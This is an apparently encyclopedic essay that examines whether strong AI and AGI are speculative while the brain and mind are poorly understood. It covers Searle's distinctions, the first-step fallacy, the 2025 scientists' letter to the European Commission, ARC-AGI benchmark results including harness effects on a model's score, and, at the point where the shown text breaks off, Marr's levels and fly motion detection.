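# Are strong AI and AGI speculative while the brain and mind are poorly understood?

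## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that would match human abilities across most or all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is conscious. Strong AI is an older term with two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind; many later writers use it simply as a synonym of AGI. A number of scientists, philosophers and advisory bodies call both of them speculative, and behind the word there is usually an argument from ignorance about the mind. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

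1. Today's AI succeeds at particular tasks.
2. Success of that kind does not accumulate into a general intelligence or a mind.
3. What is missing is knowledge of how brains and minds work, and better machines and algorithms alone do not supply it.
4. That knowledge is lacking, and nobody can say when it will come.

Therefore strong AI and AGI are speculative.

Few people who rely on this missing-knowledge argument state all of its premises, which are more independent than they seem. Premise 2 is that today's systems are not on a path to AGI. Critics call the opposite belief the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating success at a limited task as the first step on a continuous path. Premise 3 is an explanation for premise 2, but someone could accept premise 2 and reject the explanation. They might think, for instance, that current methods will stall for lack of an engineering idea unrelated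 to the brain. The argument is also much more modest than the claim that no computer could ever have general intelligence, which some writers try to prove. Someone can defend all four premises and still grant that AGI is possible.

### The systems that premise 1 describes

Most of the AI in question consists of neural networks. Boucher (2020) explains them in *Artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament, using the example of a network that detects whether a picture shows a cat. The first layer receives the pixels as numbers. Each unit in the next layer combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. This repeats through the layers until the last one produces an output that stands for "cat" or "no cat".

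A new network gives useless answers, and training improves them. Engineers feed in pictures that people have already labelled, measure how far the outputs are from the labels (the error), and let an algorithm adjust the connections slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Boucher compares the procedure to a hiker coming down a mountain in thick fog, who can see one metre in each direction and always takes the steepest way down. The hiker may get stuck in a ditch halfway, so engineers run the training again from other starting points. They also keep some of the labelled pictures back for testing, because a network can memorise its examples without learning anything that helps with new ones.

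A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Kemp (2025), in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, describes the result of the first stage as a map of the statistical relationships between tokens, the small pieces into which software cuts text. The map has billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers assume almost nothing in advance about the form of those relationships. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with a point for each correct answer.

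In older, symbolic AI, experts wrote their own knowledge into the machine as rules, so a programmer who wanted a cat recogniser had to work out what makes a cat recognisable. Boucher recalls learning image recognition that way as late as 2005. With a neural network, engineers choose the structure, the data and the measure of error, and nobody has to know how people recognise cats. Often nobody can explain why the finished network does it well. Since engineers built cat recognisers without knowing how human vision does this, premise 3 needs a reason to think general intelligence is different.

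Premise 1 has changed its meaning since 2020. Boucher's examples of what AI could do were chess and cat recognition, with one system for each task, and he could fairly write that such abilities carried over poorly to other tasks. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which brought together over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose systems. It says that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, did better than PhD-level experts on science benchmarks, and could finish some programming jobs that take a person several hours. It calls this performance "jagged" because the systems still failed at some tasks that seem simple. A defender of the argument can therefore no longer use premise 1 to mean that each system does one thing. The premise has to mean that a system which succeeds at a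 great many tasks is still only succeeding at many particular tasks, so the argument depends more on premise 2 than it did in 2020.

### Strong or weak, general or narrow

The conclusion mentions strong AI and AGI together, and official texts often treat them as the same thing. Boucher's glossary defines "strong AI" only by referring readers to "AGI", and it refers them from "weak AI" to "narrow AI", meaning AI that is competent only in a niche. Searle distinguished strong AI from weak AI in a different way.

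In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) defines weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets psychologists state their hypotheses precisely and test them. He had no objection to this view. Strong AI is the view that the right program would give a computer literal understanding and other mental states, and would thereby explain how people think. Both terms name views about the relation between programs and minds, not levels of machine, and neither view depends on how many tasks a machine can do. In Searle's counterexample to strong AI, the Chinese Room, a man writes answers in Chinese that are as good as a native speaker's but understands none of them.

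In September 2026 OpenAI presented a model called Astra. Suppose that Astra, or some successor to it, could do all the intellectual work a person can do at a desk, including work nobody had prepared it for. The system would then be general on the narrow/general distinction, but its status on Searle's distinction would be as open as before. He would deny that running the program gave the system any understanding, others would disagree, and completing more tasks would not change either side's view. Conversely, a faithful computer copy of a mouse's brain might conceivably feel something, but it would be useful only for what mice do.

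Writers on current AI systems have begun to draw similar distinctions. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a column by a chief executive who also researches AGI, divides AGI into four thresholds: reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience, and social and moral behaviour. It says the first has been met, the second is a long way off, and the third has no direct test. These judgements come from one person's research, which is still in peer review, but the distinctions between the thresholds don't depend on them.

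It matters especially for premise 3, because "how brains and minds work" covers two kinds of knowledge: how brains learn, plan and solve problems, and what makes a physical system understand or feel anything. Someone who lacks the second kind may still be able to build a machine with general abilities, even if they can't say whether it has a mind. An argument that switches between the two without distinguishing them will seem to show more about AGI than it does.

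Boucher's study mixes claims about minds with claims about abilities. To explain why AGI is not a straightforward extension of today's AI, he writes that current systems do not understand the world in a meaningful way, do not really feel emotion or empathy, lack routine human creativity, need far more information than people do to learn, and have abilities that do not generalise well. The point about emotion concerns minds, while the last two concern abilities that an experimenter can measure. "Understanding" could concern either, depending on whether it means Searle's literal understanding or reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. Boucher presents all five as limits that paradigm shifts would have to overcome to reach AGI, but a system with no emotions could still be general.

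### Three senses of "speculative"

The other ambiguous word in the conclusion is "speculative". In its mildest sense it means that the thing does not exist yet. Boucher uses the label for this reason: since AGI "does not yet exist, it belongs to the realm of speculative AI". That conclusion does not require the argument's four premises. A bridge that engineers have designed but not yet built is also speculative in this sense, however hard or easy it will be to build. Some people now dispute even the claim that AGI does not exist yet. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's Greg Brockman closed the Astra briefing by welcoming his listeners to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared three days later that AGI had already arrived. Both men sell the technology, and Brockman conceded that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is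 imminent*, observes that the meaning of "AGI" has drifted since only technical papers used it. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition one picks.

In a second sense, a thing is speculative if nobody knows how to make it. This is different from not existing yet, since a thing may not exist even though the method for making it is known. Boucher's chapter on future waves of AI includes an example alongside AGI, quantum computing. Physicists know what a quantum computer is and had built one with 54 qubits (its basic units of data) when he wrote, but a general-purpose machine would need closer to a million, so it was still a very long way off. For AGI, the claim is that nobody knows a method at all. This is the sense of "speculative" that premises 2 and 3, with the first half of premise 4, are suited to support.

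In the third sense, which concerns forecasting, a thing is speculative if there is no basis for giving it a date or a probability. This differs from the second sense because a person with no method might still estimate a date from trends or from the record of similar technologies, and a known method can run into unforeseeable delays. Only the second half of premise 4, that nobody can say when the knowledge will come, supports calling strong AI and AGI speculative in this sense, and only if premise 3 is right that everything has to wait for that knowledge.

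None of the three means "unlikely". People do hear "speculative" that way, especially in policy documents, where subjects given that label tend to be postponed. But if there is no basis for assigning a probability, there is no basis for assigning a low one. Boucher avoids this mistake. He asks policymakers to keep present and speculative challenges apart, and in the same passage he recommends examining many possible paths of development now.

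### What the official texts assert

Boucher's study is the fullest loosely official statement of the view. He wrote it in the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit for members and staff, but under its disclaimer the content is his responsibility and not the Parliament's position. He sorts AI into a first wave of symbolic systems, a second wave of systems that learn from data, and "speculative future waves", which include AGI. He writes that AGI was not possible with the technology of 2020 and that "one or more substantial paradigm shifts would be needed" to reach it. He adds, without citing a source, that most experts see fundamental limits to the current approach. He also writes that these critics disagree about whether a new paradigm would make AGI possible, or even inevitable.

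That is a firm assertion of premises 1 and 2. Boucher is much less committed to premise 3. He writes that the working of the brain "remains somewhat mysterious" and that making a digital copy of a brain would require a sufficiently accurate and complete understanding of the original. But he also considers other routes, such as letting huge populations of neural networks compete and evolve in a simulated environment, with selection for general intelligence. That would require enormous computing power but hardly any neuroscience. He thinks a paradigm shift is missing, but does not specify what kind. He also does not hold premise 4 in its strict form, because although he writes that nobody can predict the future, he makes the loose forecast that AGI will probably remain speculative for many years.

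The diagnosis in premise 3 is easier to find in a text from the year before. COMEST, the commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology, judged in its 2019 preliminary study on the ethics of AI that brain modelling was too immature for anyone to build machines from it. This claim about neuroscience is the first half of premise 4. It counts against AGI only for a reader who already accepts premise 3, because immature brain models hinder only builders who need them. Together the two texts supply all the parts of the argument, but the part about the brain and the part about paradigm shifts come from different writers.

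### The letter of November 2025 and after

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, gave a speech on flexibility in the EU's long-term budget. The budget then in force dated from 2019 and 2020, with 90% of its money allocated in advance, and she used AI as an example of something its designers had not foreseen. According to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she recalled that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" and said that the Commission now expected this "already next year".

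The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom-of-information request to find out what the sentence was based on. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission pointed to statements by Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 10 November the council published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories above 200. The signatories came from cognitive science and psychology as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

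The signatories called the executives' claims about AGI and superintelligence "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science", and they held, in CADE's summary, that no empirical data supported a prediction of imminent human-level reasoning. This objection uses "speculative" in the third sense and fits the forecasting half of premise 4. It doesn't require any view about brains, and someone could sign the letter while believing that larger language models will eventually reach AGI. A commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a prediction and to ask for independent evidence, as the letter did, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

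In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts predicted. That is a generous reading of the original sentence. "Approach human reasoning" is also so loose that the events of 2026 can hardly confirm or refute it, because the speech gave no way to weigh mathematics at the level of an Olympiad gold medal against failures at simple tasks.

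Later the same month, the unit that had published Boucher's study published a note by Kemp with a different emphasis. Kemp grants that language models are impressive and widely useful, but he worries about their reliability. They can mistake noise in their training data for a pattern and produce bizarre results on material unlike that data, and he warns that these weaknesses "might not simply disappear" with more data, more computing power or smarter training. This is a cautious version of premise 2. He also comes near premise 3, since he recommends hybrid systems which, "like the human brain", combine pattern-finding with built-in models of reasoning and of the world. But some such systems already exist, including Soar and ACT-R, two programs that model human memory, planning and reasoning explicitly. His remedy is therefore something researchers are already working on, rather than knowledge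 that nobody has, so his note gives little support to premise 4. Kemp also questions whether AGI is worth the effort, because systems for a single domain, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold2, may be a more efficient route to useful results.

Some official assessments in 2026 no longer describe AI as narrow. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the House of Commons in September that frontier models, the most capable ones, increasingly complete long and complex tasks with little or no human help once someone has set them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it "can serve many purposes, rather than solely perform a specific ...". Neither statement is a claim that AGI exists or is near, but they make the wording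 of 2020, with its chess programs and cat recognisers, hard to use as a description of current systems.

Doubt about timelines has held up better. The International AI Safety Report calls the future course of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It says progress through 2030 could plausibly "plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically", and attributes a possible slowdown to constraints on energy, chips and good data, along with unforeseen technical limits. Bengio went further in February 2026, calling the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" for systems that are likely to be very weak in some respects and dangerous in others, as Das reported in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*.

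These newer assessments also involve ignorance, but of how AI systems behave rather than how the brain works. When a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts published its first report in July 2026, its co-chair, Bengio, said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. He offered this as a reason for alarm about systems that people have already built.

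## Does success at particular tasks lead towards general intelligence?

Premise 2 holds that such systems are not on their way to general intelligence, however many tasks they master. The best-known argument for it dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers' optimism rested on a "first step fallacy", a phrase the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later took up. Dreyfus explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that people who call an early result a first step have already assumed that there will be a successful last one, although early progress doesn't ensure that more of the same will reach the goal.

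In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that success at particular tasks leads towards general intelligence as the first of four fallacies that she blames for overconfident predictions about AI. She quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who believed they were "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", and so counted any improvement to a program as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

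The comparison works because the monkey does get higher with each branch, so someone who measured only altitude would see steady improvement. But the tree has a top, and nothing the monkey has learned about branches helps it build a rocket.

Still, the comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon shows less than people often take from it. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many monkeys can climb, yet it was a step towards the moon because engineers could extend the method by building bigger rockets. Early success is not enough to infer eventual success, but pointing this out does not show that success will never come. Dreyfus went further, writing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. To support that, he needed a reason to believe that their methods could not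 be extended far enough.

His reason was common sense, which he thought depended on bodily skill. In a passage that Mitchell (2022) quoted in a lecture, he writes that researchers ran into "a discontinuity in the assumed continuum", and that the obstacle was the commonsense knowledge problem. The expert systems of the 1980s, a form of symbolic AI, illustrate this problem. They often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists who wrote their rules also relied on much knowledge they didn't know they had, and so never wrote it down.

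In 2021, Mitchell thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, still had this gap. She took common sense to include what infants seem to grasp about space, time, causes, objects and other agents, as well as the ability to abstract from particular cases and make analogies. She wrote that "no one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines," a claim that can be tested, unlike the one about the monkey.

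### Chess, Go and GPT-3

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a good example of the fallacy. Admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. It searched huge numbers of positions and scored them by criteria that its engineers had tuned for chess, so it could do nothing but play chess. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players starting in 2016, learned far more on its own. But Go and chess, unlike most things people do, have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games against itself.

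These victories also looked bigger than they were because the games are hard for people. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades was still far beyond any AI. Mitchell treats it as a separate fallacy to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Tasks people do without effort, such as holding a conversation or crossing a crowded pavement, tend to be hardest for machines, while tasks people find very hard can be comparatively easy. She includes complex mathematics among the easier tasks, along with chess and Go, so the Olympiad results of 2025 do not by themselves contradict her. Some of her readers concluded instead that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics may be easy too, and a machine might then do much of what people call intellectual work while remaining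 very bad at charades.

*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a blog post that answers Mitchell point by point, notes how quickly DeepMind went from AlphaGo to MuZero, which applied one learning procedure to board games and Atari video games. The procedure was fairly general, but DeepMind had to train MuZero afresh for each game, so each trained program could play only one.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was harder to fit into this pattern, as several of Mitchell's critics said at the time. OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, but if a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would often supply the French. It could also sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, or do simple sums, after a few examples of each, with no change to its connections between tasks. Researchers call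 this few-shot learning, and neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could do anything like it. A single training run had made GPT-3 passable at many tasks that nobody had picked in advance.

The reviewer put GPT-3 at perhaps 1% of a general intelligence and a chess program at 0.001%. Those figures are guesses, and they make sense only if a system can have a percentage of general intelligence, which Dreyfus denied. The reviewer also agreed with Mitchell that people regularly think an advance is less narrow than it is.

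Mitchell's own paper contains a better reason for doubt. A neural network can learn statistical associations that yield the right answers on a test without acquiring the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it is harder to notice when a benchmark's name suggests a broader skill than the benchmark tests. For example, machines have beaten people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which covers only a very limited form of question answering. If GPT-3's many abilities were shortcuts learned from an enormous quantity of text, it should have failed at simple tasks unlike anything in that text, and it did. GPT-3 scored 0% on a set of small visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet had published in 2019. Its successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

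### Measuring transfer

If success at particular tasks leads towards general intelligence, then training a system on one task should make it better at others, an effect researchers call transfer. Models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming and law, and a single common factor may account for much of the difference between models across many benchmarks. This pattern doesn't establish transfer, because it could arise simply from some developers training their models on more of everything. In a controlled test, researchers take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics alone, and compare the copies on other subjects.

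Researchers often train language models on mathematics because its answers are easy to mark and because they hope, as educators do, that learning it improves reasoning in general. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites cognitive neuroscience research on how it does so in people, and compares five ways of trying to give language models the same benefit. These include further training on mathematical text, training on questions and answers from across the sciences, and reinforcement learning, in which a rule rewards the model for correct solutions.

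The evidence on whether progress at one task transfers to others is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) introduces a Transferability Index, which is positive if a model's progress in mathematics carries over to another domain and negative if its performance there gets worse. Some of the other domains require reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, while conversation and following instructions require much less. Some models carried their gains over and others failed to, so transfer apparently varies between neural networks. People who think success at particular tasks never accumulates and people who think it always does both have to account for this variation.

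A system can also excel at a task without learning what would carry over to other tasks. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this using planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits well enough to predict them, and Newton later found the law of force behind them, which also explains tides and falling apples. The researchers had a model that predicted orbits very accurately, and they wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law.

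The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model a small amount of information about a new task and see how it fills in the rest. A few data points always fit many continuations, so the one the model produces shows what it has carried over from its earlier training. Here the new task was to predict the forces acting on the planets. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, its predictions should have tended towards Newton's forces, but they did not. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, and it returned a nonsensical law of force.

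Someone who had seen only the orbits would have thought the model was well on its way to learning physics. This is a small example of the first-step fallacy, and it is better evidence for Mitchell's argument than the monkey is. But the model was specialised in orbital mechanics, so the result doesn't show how a model also trained on physics textbooks would do. The same paper reports that models that do better on these probes also do better after further training on tasks that depend on the same underlying laws. Experimenters can therefore detect the difference between a shortcut and something deeper, and that difference has practical effects.

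### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 2, because he built its puzzles to defeat memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in all the enclosed shapes. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is unique, and the only background knowledge required is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. This overlaps a good deal with the infant knowledge that Mitchell said no one could give to machines. The design fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how good it is at any one of them.

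For five years language models made no progress on the puzzles, however large they became. Programs that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations did somewhat better, and one of them won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, and a month later *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* questioned whether such a score was evidence of intelligence at all. But the practice puzzles can't have been the whole explanation, because o3 also worked in a new way, generating a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it gave an answer.

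In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version of the test, the ARC Prize Foundation credits this kind of reasoning. Language models without it still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. So Dreyfus's picture was right about making language models larger, which did not get them past these puzzles, but developers did get past them with an engineering idea.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing power, scored 24.03%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

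By this time the foundation had begun to doubt what high scores on the first two versions meant. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use these numbers for those colours, but the staff had given the model only the numbers and had never mentioned ARC. Evidently its training had included a lot of ARC material. The foundation suspects that the problem goes beyond leaked answers. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this for millions of puzzles. The test puzzles would still be new to the model, but each would be similar to one it had practised on. The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not.

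The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and must even work out what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and avoided resemblance to existing games. They also considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be much shorter than two separate programs. They made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the public ones would help less.

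The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the level is worth (h/a)², capped just above the human standard. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level. A system that finds the solution by trying everything will therefore score close to zero. Later levels count for more than early ones.

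The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some ordinary people can finish each one, though most people would not finish all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Official scores on the private games rose faster than they had on either earlier version:

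| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

### Astra's two scores

Astra has a second score on the same games, 99.9%, and newspapers mostly printed that one. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each new screen to the model, sends its move back to the game and controls how much of the earlier game the model receives.

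OpenAI had raised the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before each move, and that the official harness discarded it after the move. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes but none of the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

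OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use. When Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its hidden reasoning from move to move and used compaction. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

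The change of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, though some harnesses do supply the intelligence themselves. In an example from the foundation, outside researchers wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, where the researchers' ideas were of no use.

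The Provider Adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, and contains no ideas about games. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models and with March, but the 99.9% is more relevant to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from scratch.

In that setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation admits that it had expected even a machine that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person, and that it had built the scoring around that expectation.

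In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In another experiment, where it could run its own code, it wrote a small program for finding its way through a maze, added others for fighting and for moving guards, and used one more to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Unlike the orbit model, which predicted well without any usable law behind its predictions, Astra wrote down rules and tested them. These notes are hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra was matching each screen to a remembered one, though they don't prove that its moves depended on the rules it had written.

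It is still unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Developers do not publish their training data, and the foundation warns that a company could train a model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called targeted training a plausible cause of that model's jump, which Anthropic had not explained. No one has confirmed such training for Opus 5 or shown it for Astra. If Astra was trained this way, a defender of premise 2 could call its result one more success at a particular task. But that task would be learning the rules and aim of a small world without being told them, which is very different from playing chess.

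### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more careful claim than his welcome to the AGI era suggests. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". This is probably best read as a hedged claim that AGI has arrived. However, Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, maintains that OpenAI never made the claim and that only Huang did.

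People who think success at particular tasks leads towards general intelligence point mainly to the range of tasks a single model can do. One model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, where its predecessor had scored 78.5%. It could also learn unfamiliar games. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Sceptics can no longer object that the machine does only one thing, as they could with Deep Blue.

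However, Kamradt's phrase ends with "on the benchmark", and his foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and each action always has the same result, unlike most situations at work or at home. A score of 99.9% would have led to fewer headlines about AGI if the test's name did not include the term. Mitchell repeats an old proposal by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that researchers who are tempted to call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands.

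Other critics, such as the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who uses the term "jagged AGI", point to the same unevenness that the International AI Safety Report describes. How much this counts against the claim depends on the definition of AGI. Strengths can make up for weaknesses if AGI means matching people on average, but if it means matching them at nearly everything, the test is a system's weakest abilities, and Astra's mathematics scores are almost irrelevant.

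Manolo Remiddi, another critic quoted in Entrepreneur, wants AGI to mean "the point where you can trust the output without checking". This definition is too strict, because employers check people's work too, but reliability matters a great deal in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a job of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Benchmarks made of short questions barely measure this weakness. Entrepreneur's engineer reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 have nearly the same scores on several benchmarks but produce noticeably different work. The engineer also reports that in tests by the company Snorkel AI, Fable tended to fail by losing valid work partway through a task.

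The ARC Prize Foundation offers an explanation for the unevenness in its technical report of spring 2026. It argues that reasoning models can automate work in a domain if they know enough about it and there is an exact way to check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In other domains, it says, they do worse because they still depend on training for particular tasks, though they are now trained on ways of reasoning instead of on answers. The foundation adds that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way. That seems exaggerated, since a good lawyer may reason badly about medicine, but people do manage in many domains where they can't find out immediately whether they were right.

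This is the best recent version of premise 2, and it comes from people who take AI progress seriously. Astra's result is some evidence against it, because ARC-AGI-3 was designed so that knowledge of a domain would not help, yet Astra did well. But the benchmark's games still satisfy the second condition, because the game itself shows whether the player has won. Nobody has yet shown comparable learning where success is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only after years.

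If AGI means matching human abilities across most or all cognitive tasks, the claim that it has arrived is unproven, because the evidence comes overwhelmingly from work with checkable answers and people do a great deal of other work. Critics who are certain that it has not arrived would have a stronger case if they named ordinary desk jobs that the newest systems fail at, and tested those systems in conditions that let them keep a memory.

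### The form of premise 2 that survives

Premise 2 can no longer mean that success at particular tasks never carries over to others. Few-shot learning was already hard to reconcile with that view, and some models do carry gains in mathematics into other subjects. It is also no longer safe to say that machines lack infant common sense, at least the part of it that ARC-AGI-3 requires. But grid puzzles have little bearing on whether a machine can play charades or navigate a crowded pavement.

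A more modest version of premise 2 survives, close to what Bar-Hillel originally said. High scores on a set of tasks, even a large and varied set, are not enough reason to expect similar performance on tasks of a different kind. That expectation needs separate evidence, and there is still little evidence for open-ended work without quick feedback. This version supports the claim that nobody has shown that today's methods lead to AGI, but not the claim that they don't lead there. Premise 3 is that today's methods fall short of AGI because the brain is poorly understood. If it is an open question whether they will fall short, there may be no shortfall to explain.

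## How much is known about how brains produce thought and behaviour?

Premise 4 is that scientists lack knowledge of how brains and minds work, and that nobody can say when they will have it. UNESCO's commission took a similar view of brain modelling in 2019. Since then, neuroscientists have mapped a fly's whole brain and half a billion connections in a mouse's brain, so this view may be out of date, depending on what counts as understanding a brain.

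### Problem, procedure and mechanism

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made the influential argument that understanding a system that processes information requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses and what physical mechanism carries out the procedure. These are partly independent, since different procedures can solve the same problem and different mechanisms can carry out the same procedure.

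Researchers have at least partial answers at every level for how a fly senses motion. The problem is to tell which way the scene is moving across the eye, which the fly needs to know to steer. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a procedure for this after studying how beetles turn to follow moving patterns. Suppose two neighbouring light detectors, A on the left and B on the right, respond briefly when a bright edge passes, and the edge takes 20 milliseconds to get from one to the other. The procedure delays A's signal by 20 milliseconds and then multiplies it by B's. If the edge is moving right, A's delayed signal arrives just as B responds, and the product is large. If the edge is moving left, B responds first and A's delayed signal arrives 40 milliseconds later, when B has stopped responding, so the product is zero. A mirror-image version detects movement to the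 left.

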